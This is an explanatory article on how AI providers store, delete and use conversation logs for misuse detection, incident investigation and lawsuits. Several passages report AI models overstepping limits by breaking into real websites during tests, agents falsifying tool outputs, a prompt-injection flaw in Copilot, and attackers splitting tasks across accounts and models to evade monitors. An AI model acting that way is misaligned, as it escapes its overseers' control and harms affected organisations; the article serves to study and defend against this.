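# Keeping or Deleting AI Conversation Logs: Safety Auditing, Privacy and Legal Discovery

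## What a conversation log is and why its retention is disputed

A conversation log is a company's stored record of the text a user sent to its AI model and the model's answers. The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the text, such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which runs Claude. A model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task by calling software tools such as a file reader or a web browser. The log then includes the tool calls and their results. Metadata is data about an exchange other than its text, such as the account, time, model and network address.

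Providers store logs to show users their earlier chats, to improve their models and to look for misuse. But logs can leak, and a court or the police can demand them. The disagreement over how much to store sharpened in 2026. Since June, Anthropic's rule has been to store prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose arrangements had ruled storage out, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a different approach, using software that looks for misuse across related exchanges and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the text.

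### The records one chat message leaves

When a person with a ChatGPT account asks about a medicine, the question and answer stay in the saved chat history until the user deletes them or, in a workplace account, until they are deleted under the employer's retention policy. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the metadata the company also collects, including the network address, browser type, date and time of the request, and device name. If the user attached a lab report, ChatGPT may save that file separately from the chat. Some data, such as chat titles, can also be stored on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*.

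A "temporary chat" doesn't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The provider also runs a safety classifier, an automated system that scores exchanges for signs of prohibited use and flags those that may break the provider's rules. Scoring and flagging don't require storing the text. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, filters prompts and answers in real time and can have a second AI model review a sample of suspicious ones. It stores no text for this automated review, but it separately keeps prompts and answers for human reviewers, who can open only those that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern.

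The score is a separate record and can be kept longer than the text it rates. For flagged consumer chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for the text and seven for the score. Between those limits, the company can tell that an account was once flagged, but it may no longer have the text it would need to check whether the flag was right.

OpenAI keeps different records when the same question comes from another company's software through the programming interface (API). In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes two main kinds. Abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts, answers and classifier outputs. "Application state" is the data a feature must store to work, such as an answer kept on disk until the customer's software collects it. OpenAI may also cache the numbers the model computed while processing the prompt, keeping them for up to a day so that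 it can reuse them when another request begins the same way.

Users' own choices can create more copies. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, a de-identified copy can stay in the training pipeline for up to five years. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down creates a feedback record that lasts as long.

### The records one agent task leaves

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a manual for companies that need to inspect their employees' sessions, includes a short sample transcript. In it, a user asks Claude in one line to fix a failing test in a file. The model replies that it will read the file first, and calls a tool named Read with the file's path. The tool returns the file's contents, and the model then reports that it has corrected an out-of-date expiry time in the test. The transcript records all of this with timestamps, the name of the model that answered and the user's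 account identifier.

The user typed only one line, but the log now contains the contents of the file. If the task had been to sort an inbox, it would contain other people's emails. Anthropic warns that passwords and personal data in these transcripts are not masked, so a log can hold far more than a privacy officer would like. The transcripts are also incomplete and can lack what an investigator needs. They omit the model's reasoning, replace images with placeholders and, by default, shorten long tool results. They cover only what reached Anthropic's servers, so they have no record of a file that the agent's software touched on the user's machine but did not send.

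Several other parties may hold records of the same task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a plain-text transcript to the user's disk and by default sends usage metrics to Anthropic and error reports to an outside firm, Sentry, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Outside services connected to an agent keep what they receive under their own policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a browsing agent, since withdrawn, that took screenshots of the pages it visited and stored them with the chat. Cursor sells a coding tool built on other companies' models and has agreements under which those companies store nothing. Cursor itself stores the session transcripts and snapshots of the virtual machine because the agent cannot work without them, according to its reply to a customer in the forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*.

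### Deleting a chat from view and deleting its stored copies

When a user deletes a saved chat, two things happen at different times. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. In between, the user cannot get the chat back, though OpenAI may still have it. Other records of the same exchange follow rules of their own:

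| Record | What happens after the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Saved chat history | OpenAI hides it at once and erases the stored copy later |
| File saved separately from the chat | It stays until the user deletes the file as well |
| Text that a classifier flagged | Anthropic may keep it despite the deletion |
| De-identified copy | It stays, since OpenAI has already cut its link to the account |
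| Model already trained on the chat | Anthropic does not remove the chat's influence |
| Backup of a deleted file | OpenAI may hold it for up to 30 more days |

Some delete buttons do not delete the provider's copy of a conversation. A user who deletes a conversation in Claude's add-in for Microsoft Word removes it only from the add-in. If the employer has switched on Anthropic's transcript service, the session stays there until the end of its retention window, the time between an exchange and the deletion of its log. Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the office chat program Slack, also keeps transcripts, and Anthropic notes that deleting a Slack message does not remove it from a transcript that already includes it. That transcript also includes messages from colleagues in the thread and from guests outside the company.

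Archiving changes even less, because it only hides a chat. In the forum post *Codex Cloud needs real deletion, not just archive, for developer session history*, one developer asked OpenAI for a real delete function, arguing that a single coding session may contain sensitive information.

### The parties and what each wants

Safety staff want to read many exchanges together. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each attempt looks minor on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) likewise says that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. The two providers disagree less about whether this context is needed than about who must hold it and who may look at it.

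Users mostly want a deleted chat to be gone. When people learned in 2025 that OpenAI was preserving deleted chats under a court order, one user posted, "You're telling me my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted". The post, which VentureBeat quoted, drew more than a million views.

Business customers must protect their own secrets and keep promises to their clients. The newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of the 30-day rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark for AI models, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. Many of these customers want logs of their own but object to the provider keeping a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell large customers an interface for exporting their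 employees' conversations, and OpenAI's *Compliance API for Enterprise Customers* lists tools for collecting legal evidence among its uses.

Data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law, such as the Information Commissioner in the United Kingdom, expect a company to have a reason for each piece of personal data it holds and to delete the data once that reason has lapsed. The parties to a lawsuit want evidence, sometimes from one person's account and sometimes from millions. The police usually want a record of what a particular suspect typed and when. Both can use text that the provider stored for other reasons, as long as it still exists when they ask for it.

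### Legal and technical terms

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can be required to hand over relevant evidence, including electronic records. A preservation order is a court order not to delete material that may be evidence. It suspends deletion but does not give the opposing side access to the material. OpenAI was placed under such an order in the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against it. In a legal hold, an organisation suspends deletion without a court order because it expects the material to be needed in a legal matter.

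Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. The provider still receives the text, and its software can scan it. Even under such contracts, Anthropic keeps classifier results and may keep text that it needs to combat misuse, while OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

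De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers from a log. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. The promise is needed because the remaining text can still identify a person who mentions a rare illness, a job and a home town. Automated redaction has similar limits. When Claude Code users agree to share a session with Anthropic, the software removes API keys and access tokens that match known patterns, but uploads the source code and the rest of the conversation unchanged.

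### Consumer accounts and business contracts

Nearly every rule about logs depends on the type of agreement that covers the user. A person with a consumer account accepts the provider's standard terms, and the provider decides what to store and why, within the law and the settings it offers. Under a business contract, the organisation buying the service makes much of that decision. In its standard contract for business customers, OpenAI (2025) calls itself a "data processor", a term from European law for a company that handles personal data on another's instructions. The contract makes the customer responsible for choices such as retention periods. OpenAI also promises to tell the customer about any police demand for the customer's data, where the law allows.

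Privacy protections differ between consumer and business accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user's setting permits it, but on business customers' data only if the customer has chosen to provide it. A business account gives an employee some added privacy from the provider but less from the employer, whose administrators may read the chats. If the employee asks OpenAI to erase personal data, OpenAI can pass the request to the employer.

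The same product can fall under different rules depending on how a customer gets access to it. Claude Code falls under consumer terms when someone signs in with a personal plan and under business terms when they use a company's key. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Amazon is the data processor under the contract for customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so those customers must check Amazon's retention rules.

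### Five questions for a retention policy

Anyone who sets or judges a policy for conversation logs has five things to decide.

1. What to keep. Text, metadata and classifier scores are separable, and a provider can discard the text of an exchange while keeping its score.
2. For what purpose. Catching attackers, reconstructing an accident, training a model and obeying a record-keeping law call for different records, and a log kept for one purpose is available for the others unless something prevents it.
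3. For how long. The length means little without the starting point. Anthropic's 30 days for ordinary API traffic run from the moment it receives or generates the text, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*; OpenAI's 30 days for a saved ChatGPT conversation run from the user's deletion, which may come years later or never.
4. In whose hands. The provider, the customer or a cloud company can hold the log, and one party can hold the text while another holds the encryption key. Under Anthropic's newer arrangement for business customers, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic: the safety data goes into the customer's own storage.
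5. Who may read it. A policy has to cover software as well as people, since a promise that no employee can see a conversation leaves open what the provider's automated systems may do with it.

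## Detecting misuse that shows only across many conversations

Providers' main safety argument for storing conversation logs is that some attackers never send a request that looks harmful by itself. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, in which someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. System administrators ask such questions every day, but a person who asks all of them may be preparing a break-in. A provider can notice the combination only if it still has some record of the first conversation when the second takes place. That record could be the full text, or it could be a score or a count, which would reveal much less about the user.

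### Checking each request alone

In the simplest arrangement, a safety classifier scores each exchange as it happens, and the provider blocks or allows it based on the score. Checking exchanges one at a time is enough for some harms. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic filed 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material found by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images. One match is enough to identify the material, regardless of what else the account has done.

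Checks of this kind are also getting better at harder cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. When tuned to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Running the classifier on an extra processor cut the model's output speed by only 0.6%, so a provider could check all its traffic this way without storing any of it. But such a classifier has no information about what the same person did last week or is doing now from a second account.

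### Adding up weak signals

Cross-request detection adds a memory to the classifier. It works in five steps:

1. Score. The classifier rates each exchange, and the provider stores the rating even when it is too low to justify a block.
2. Link. Software groups the exchanges that may come from one person or team, using the account, the API key, the network address or a similarity in what they ask.
3. Accumulate. The software adds up the scores or flags in each group over a period of days or weeks.
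4. Set a threshold. A group whose total passes a chosen level goes to review. A lower level catches more attackers and more innocent people.
5. Review. A person or a second AI model looks at what the group did and decides whether to act.

Most of this process requires only scores and metadata. The review also requires the conversation text, as does the linking step if the software groups exchanges by content.

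Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built and tested a version that links conversations by their text. Their software turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations from any account. The software keeps the most suspicious transcripts in each cluster. When the combined score of these transcripts passes a threshold, a language model reads them alongside the new request and decides whether to refuse it. The language model reads so few requests that about 99% of traffic is barely delayed.

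The researchers hid attacks in harmless traffic and compared this system with a monitor that sees one conversation at a time. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system with a memory caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, and both systems wrongly refusing about 1.5% of harmless conversations, the system with a memory caught 66% of campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The memory helped modestly, but both systems caught a smaller share of attacks when attacks were rarer. Attacks are probably much rarer still in a commercial provider's traffic.

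### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 2% of an ordinary user's. A single flag then means very little. If the provider banned every account with at least one flag, it would ban 87% of ordinary users by the time they had sent 100 requests. Counting flags works better. If each request has the same chance *p* of a flag, independently of the others, the probability of at least *k* flags in *n* requests is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests out of *n*. This gives:

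| History | Threshold | Attackers caught | Ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 6 flags | 94% | 1.5% |
| 20 requests | 2 flags | 61% | 6% |

Over 100 requests, the classifier flags the attacker ten times on average and the ordinary user twice, so a threshold of six flags separates them fairly well. Over 20 requests, the averages are 2 and 0.4, and chance variation makes the two harder to tell apart. A longer history therefore makes the same classifier more useful, although how long it should be is a separate decision.

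Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. Even with the longer history, about 1.55% of the other 9,999 accounts also cross the threshold, or roughly 155 innocent accounts for each attacker. With the shorter history, there are nearly 1,000 for each attacker caught. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption. AI Productivity reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of accounts, and the count leaves out attackers the company missed.

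Because the counting needs only stored scores, a provider could delete every prompt immediately, keep a table of accounts, times and flags, and still catch 94% of these attackers. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the table which of the 156 accounts belongs to the attacker and which belong to novelists, nurses or security students. Without the conversations, the provider would have to ban them all or find some other way to check them.

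Anthropic also made this argument in its June announcement of the 30-day rule, which says the data will help "identify and reduce false positives" (quoted in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*). Some bans are wrongful. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans. These figures don't measure the error rate of cross-request detection, because they cover bans of every kind and not everyone with a good case appeals.

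A provider could also store only the text of flagged exchanges. In the example, it would keep 2% of what ordinary users write, and the reviewer would still see the flagged requests. But the reviewer would not see the harmless-looking conversation around those requests, which may be needed to understand them.

The example makes counting look more effective than it is, for two reasons. First, real flags are not independent. Someone who tests companies' defences for a living may set off the classifier as often as a criminal does, and would then cross the threshold 94% of the time. Second, an attacker can open more accounts. If the attacker spreads the 100 requests evenly over five accounts and the provider counts each account separately, the chance that any of them reaches six flags falls to about 5.5%. If the provider can link the accounts, the chance returns to 94%.

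### The threats that providers say need a history

The first is repeated probing with slightly reworded requests. A count of refusals doesn't show whether a user is trying the same thing each time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how similar the refused requests are, and treats high similarity as a strong sign of an attempt to get past the safeguards. This comparison requires the text of the requests or an embedding of it.

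Brown and colleagues found evidence that a monitoring system can detect misuse across accounts. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attempts to attack their system under 1,159 user identities. The researchers had designed it to detect attacks split between accounts, but it also caught ordinary attempts to trick the model, because the testers reused variants of the same trick under new names. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but more text within a single conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens (word fragments).

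Anthropic also says that its classifiers can detect state espionage and data extortion campaigns only by analyzing many requests together. Its latest threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes examples of both from December 2025 to August 2026. In one extortion operation, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing the conversation history the next morning can help identify and ban such attackers, but it won't stop the theft.

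Misuse through stolen credentials is difficult to detect because the thief and the owner use the same account. The extortionists used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' requests. Because a request to scan a network might be normal for one owner and very strange for another, the provider needs some record of the owner's usual behaviour to judge it.

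Finally, attackers split work between accounts. A man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba ran a much larger campaign to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Splitting can also hide the purpose of the work. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, one model broke hard hacking exercises into small, ordinary-looking jobs for a second model that never saw the whole plan. A standard monitor caught this arrangement only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. The researchers also cite late-2025 threat reports from Google and OpenAI as evidence that real attackers already spread their work this way.

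Some deceptions would be hard to detect even with every message available. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 real users talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". An investigator also had to know what the studio was telling its customers in order to recognise the fraud.

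### How investigators found the published cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. The attackers posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work. The operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims.

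Anthropic says only that the attack's "sustained nature" eventually triggered detection. It does not say which records triggered it, how long the attack had been running or how old the earliest useful log was. Some of the evidence it describes is metadata. At peak, the attackers sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out. Anthropic used these patterns to show that software, not a person, was directing most of the work. A provider could record all of this without keeping the text of the conversations. The text would have been more useful for working out which organisations the group had attacked and what it had stolen.

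The cases in the 2026 threat report started in several ways. A tip from a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata to find the networks of fake accounts that resell access to Claude. For many other cases, it credits "internal investigations" or "internal detections" without further detail.

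In May 2026 a classifier blocked someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation uncovered a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content of its traffic, though its developers also used Claude through accounts without that protection. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. This is the most direct published example of a zero-data-retention contract hindering an investigation. The classifier that gave the first warning checked a single request, and it would have worked without any stored data.

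The closest thing to a demonstration of what a stored window of logs can reveal is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and a few with possible military uses. It is hard to see how counting flags could have separated the two.

### The Risk Report's case for retention

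Anthropic set out its argument most fully in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models may pose. In a passage quoted by Axios, the company calls 30-day retention on its most capable models "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expects the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors don't follow. Anthropic's willingness to take that risk suggests that it probably believes its argument, but the argument still needs data to support it.

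The report also argues, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that an attacker who takes over a customer's account or key can turn the model against that customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is its strongest evidence, because these were real attacks that single-request checks missed. It also gives business customers a selfish reason to accept storage. But Anthropic gives no figure more precise than "several", and looking across requests could mean comparing scores, metadata or text.

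The same report describes an accident that is a better argument for keeping transcripts. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors rate the model's answers, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the recording of flags, so there were no scores to count. Anthropic could check what had happened only because it still had the transcripts. It ran a newer model over them, which flagged 62 exchanges that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and found no worrying misuse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes the company as now seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

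A stored score is only as accurate as the classifier that produced it, but a provider that also keeps the text can score it again with a better classifier. The accident is a poor argument for the rule Anthropic adopted, though, because the gap lasted eleven months and a 30-day window would have erased most of the transcripts before anyone thought to look.

Storing logs doesn't guarantee that anyone will review them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access. In three incidents, the models broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records.

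### Was the stored text necessary?

The published cases mostly show that investigators used stored text, not that they needed it. To show need, a provider would have to run two systems on the same traffic, one with scores and metadata and one with the full conversations, and report which attackers the first one missed. None of these reports contains such a comparison. The experiment by Brown and colleagues comes closest, but it compares a system that reads across accounts with one that reads a single conversation, and it doesn't include a system that only counts old scores.

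Whether it is worth storing the text of every conversation also depends on the task. The case is fairly weak for noticing a campaign, since volume, speed, shared infrastructure and accumulated flags can each reveal one. It is stronger for detecting probing and tasks split across conversations, where the clue is the similarity between requests, although embeddings might be enough. Text is hard to replace for deciding who is guilty. Anthropic can require a suspicious user to prove their identity, which may expose a reseller or someone in a blocked country, but a verified name doesn't show what the person was doing.

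The June rule, which Anthropic has since relaxed for some customers, covers only Fable and Mythos. Yet apart from one case of illicit copying, every misuse case in Anthropic's latest threat report involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic can reply that stronger models would do more damage in the same hands and that it shouldn't have to wait for a disaster before acting. That is a reasonable precaution, but customers who are certain to lose some privacy may fairly ask for more than an argument about what might happen.

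### Attackers who move to downloadable models

Critics of retention can also reply that serious attackers will stop using hosted models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some capable models and run them on their own hardware, where no provider sees or logs their prompts. The security blogger at ai.rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a storage rule burdens the law-abiding customers who stay and does little to hinder attackers.

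Some users move to another provider when one blocks them. The developers of the biological research platform built a mechanism that took requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic also saw employees of Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, give up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switch to two models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. American companies host both of those models, so better detection at one provider may just move the misuse to another.

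But the same cases show how much attackers want the hosted models. The research platform's operator came back within days of the ban. Another criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. One reason is that a hosted model can make a weaker free one more capable. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the openly downloadable gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could delegate parts of the work to OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.2. An attacker with a free model may still need a hosted one for the difficult parts, and those requests pass through a provider's systems.

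The critics' reply therefore weakens the case for storage less when hosted models are further ahead of free ones. Where a free model does the job equally well, keeping everyone's text gives little protection against a determined attacker, though it can still help a customer whose key was stolen. This favours limiting any storage rule to models with a real lead and reconsidering it as free models catch up.

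## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

To detect misuse, a provider needs only enough information to decide which accounts to review. After a death or a break-in, investigators have to establish who did what, in what order and why, and may have to convince a court. That takes a fuller record, which must still exist when the investigation starts, possibly months later.

### What an investigator needs from a log

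*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a worker's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The public reports don't explain why the model complied. It may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts at each intermediate step, the model's written reasoning and its output; a score for how suspicious the exchange looked would not be enough.

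Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what to record when someone attacks an agent. Together with the list by Ezell and colleagues, their recommendations include:

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Full text in order | Whether the user or the model raised an idea, and what led up to each answer |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent changed, and what it had read before it acted |
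| System instructions (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Whether the operator's own wording caused the fault |
| Model version and settings | Which model an investigator must run to reproduce the behaviour |
| Links between accounts, sessions and agents | Who started the task, and whose permissions the agent used |
| The agent's memory, with every change to it | Whether an attacker planted false information earlier |

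Proving which version of a model produced an answer is harder than it sounds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts and tool calls, the provider has the model, and the regulator has only the assistant's answers and what the firm hands over. The provider updates the model before the regulator investigates, so the regulator can no longer test the version that gave those answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to issue a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each answer to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Investigators don't yet have a standard way to get such a record.

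Some of the evidence disappears within seconds. The context window is everything the model receives for one request, including documents that the software fetched without the user seeing them. Unless someone logs it, it is usually lost when the request ends. The fetched documents may still exist months later, but their contents may have changed. A provider that stores only the user's message and the final answer therefore can't reconstruct the rest later. A company that deploys someone else's model may have gaps in its records too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that such a company may be unable to monitor the context that users supply.

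An investigator also has to show that nobody altered the log. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and to list everyone who has handled the file since. But a hash can't show that the log was accurate when the software wrote it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents had deliberately falsified tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts examined after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Investigators therefore benefit from a second record that the agent can't write to, such as a network log from a separate machine.

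### What scores and metadata can still show

If the provider has deleted the text but kept the classifier scores and metadata, an investigator can still establish when the account was active, from which network addresses, which model answered, how often the classifier flagged the exchanges and whether the flags became more frequent. If staff banned the account, the date of the ban shows that they had noticed a problem by then. Shared account details may reveal a second account. Ezell and colleagues consider timestamps, identifiers and locations useful for investigating all three kinds of cause they distinguish: the system's design, the circumstances of its use and the model's own errors.

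These records help investigators narrow a search, but they rarely explain an event. They don't show whether the model helped or refused, so investigators need the text of the answer when the dispute is about what the model said.

### Violence by a user: Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled her ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers checked it for violations of OpenAI's rules and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but didn't tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

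Roughly a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, and some wanted to contact Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before contacting police.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* that OpenAI had contacted the force after the shooting, and that police were also reviewing electronic devices and online activity. When the police published the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. It gave that account to the police as well.

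O'Leary writes that under OpenAI's newer rules, the company would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. To reach that conclusion, OpenAI presumably still had the conversations, or at least detailed notes by the reviewers, though O'Leary doesn't list what it had kept from either account.

OpenAI had begun to loosen its referral rules before the shooting became public. On advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, it stopped requiring a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the risk as imminent. After the shooting, it promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to reassess periodically the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting on 24 February and asked for a direct point of contact for the police,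 which OpenAI agreed to set up. These changes are commitments that a company made under government pressure. They affect when OpenAI contacts the police, but O'Leary promises nothing about how long it stores chats.

As far as prevention goes, critics of retention are right that the failure lay in how reviewers responded to a flag, not in keeping the log. The reviewers had the evidence in June 2025, and storing it for another year wouldn't have changed their decision. If they had called the police that week, a retention window of a few days might have been enough.

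The stored record was still useful for judging the decision afterwards. If OpenAI had kept only a score and the date of the ban, neither the police nor a court could have worked out from its records whether the reviewers had acted reasonably. This is an argument for keeping the text of the tiny share of accounts that staff have reviewed and banned, which doesn't require keeping everyone's.

The second account is a better but still incomplete argument for ordinary storage. If no classifier had flagged it, an exception for flagged accounts would not have preserved its text. But OpenAI found the account once it had the attacker's name, which suggests that account details were enough to locate it. The company hasn't disclosed when the attacker used the account or what she wrote, so outsiders can't tell how much the conversations added to the investigation.

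### Harm to a user: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their complaint, his father searched Adam's phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, and instead found months of conversations with ChatGPT.

The parents took their main figures from these conversations. They counted 213 times that Adam mentioned suicide and 1,275 times that ChatGPT did. They also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By their count, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

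An investigator could have reconstructed that rise from stored scores alone. If the allegation is correct, the scores would also show that the software registered a worsening risk for months while the conversations continued. They would not show ChatGPT's replies, which the lawsuit is largely about.

In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the service, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also accused the parents of quoting selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both accounts are arguments in a lawsuit, not a court's findings, and both draw support from the same log. A judge or jury would need the messages to decide whether a referral to a helpline ended a dangerous exchange or only interrupted it.

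The family got access through the phone, but OpenAI stores ChatGPT's saved history on its servers. The father could read it because Adam hadn't deleted it, so the user's choices mattered here at least as much as the provider's retention policy. If Adam had used temporary chats or cleared his history, the family might have found nothing and had no reason to ask OpenAI for anything. OpenAI might also have erased its copy within about a month under its ordinary deletion schedule.

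### Misbehaviour by a model: Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun during a similar kind of test. Two days later, Anthropic began a search of its own transcripts that uncovered three break-ins by its models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the break-ins came from six test runs and affected three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected.

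In the most damaging incident, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look and reached two of the organisations before publishing, neither of which had noticed anything. Without the stored transcripts, the victims might never have learned what had happened.

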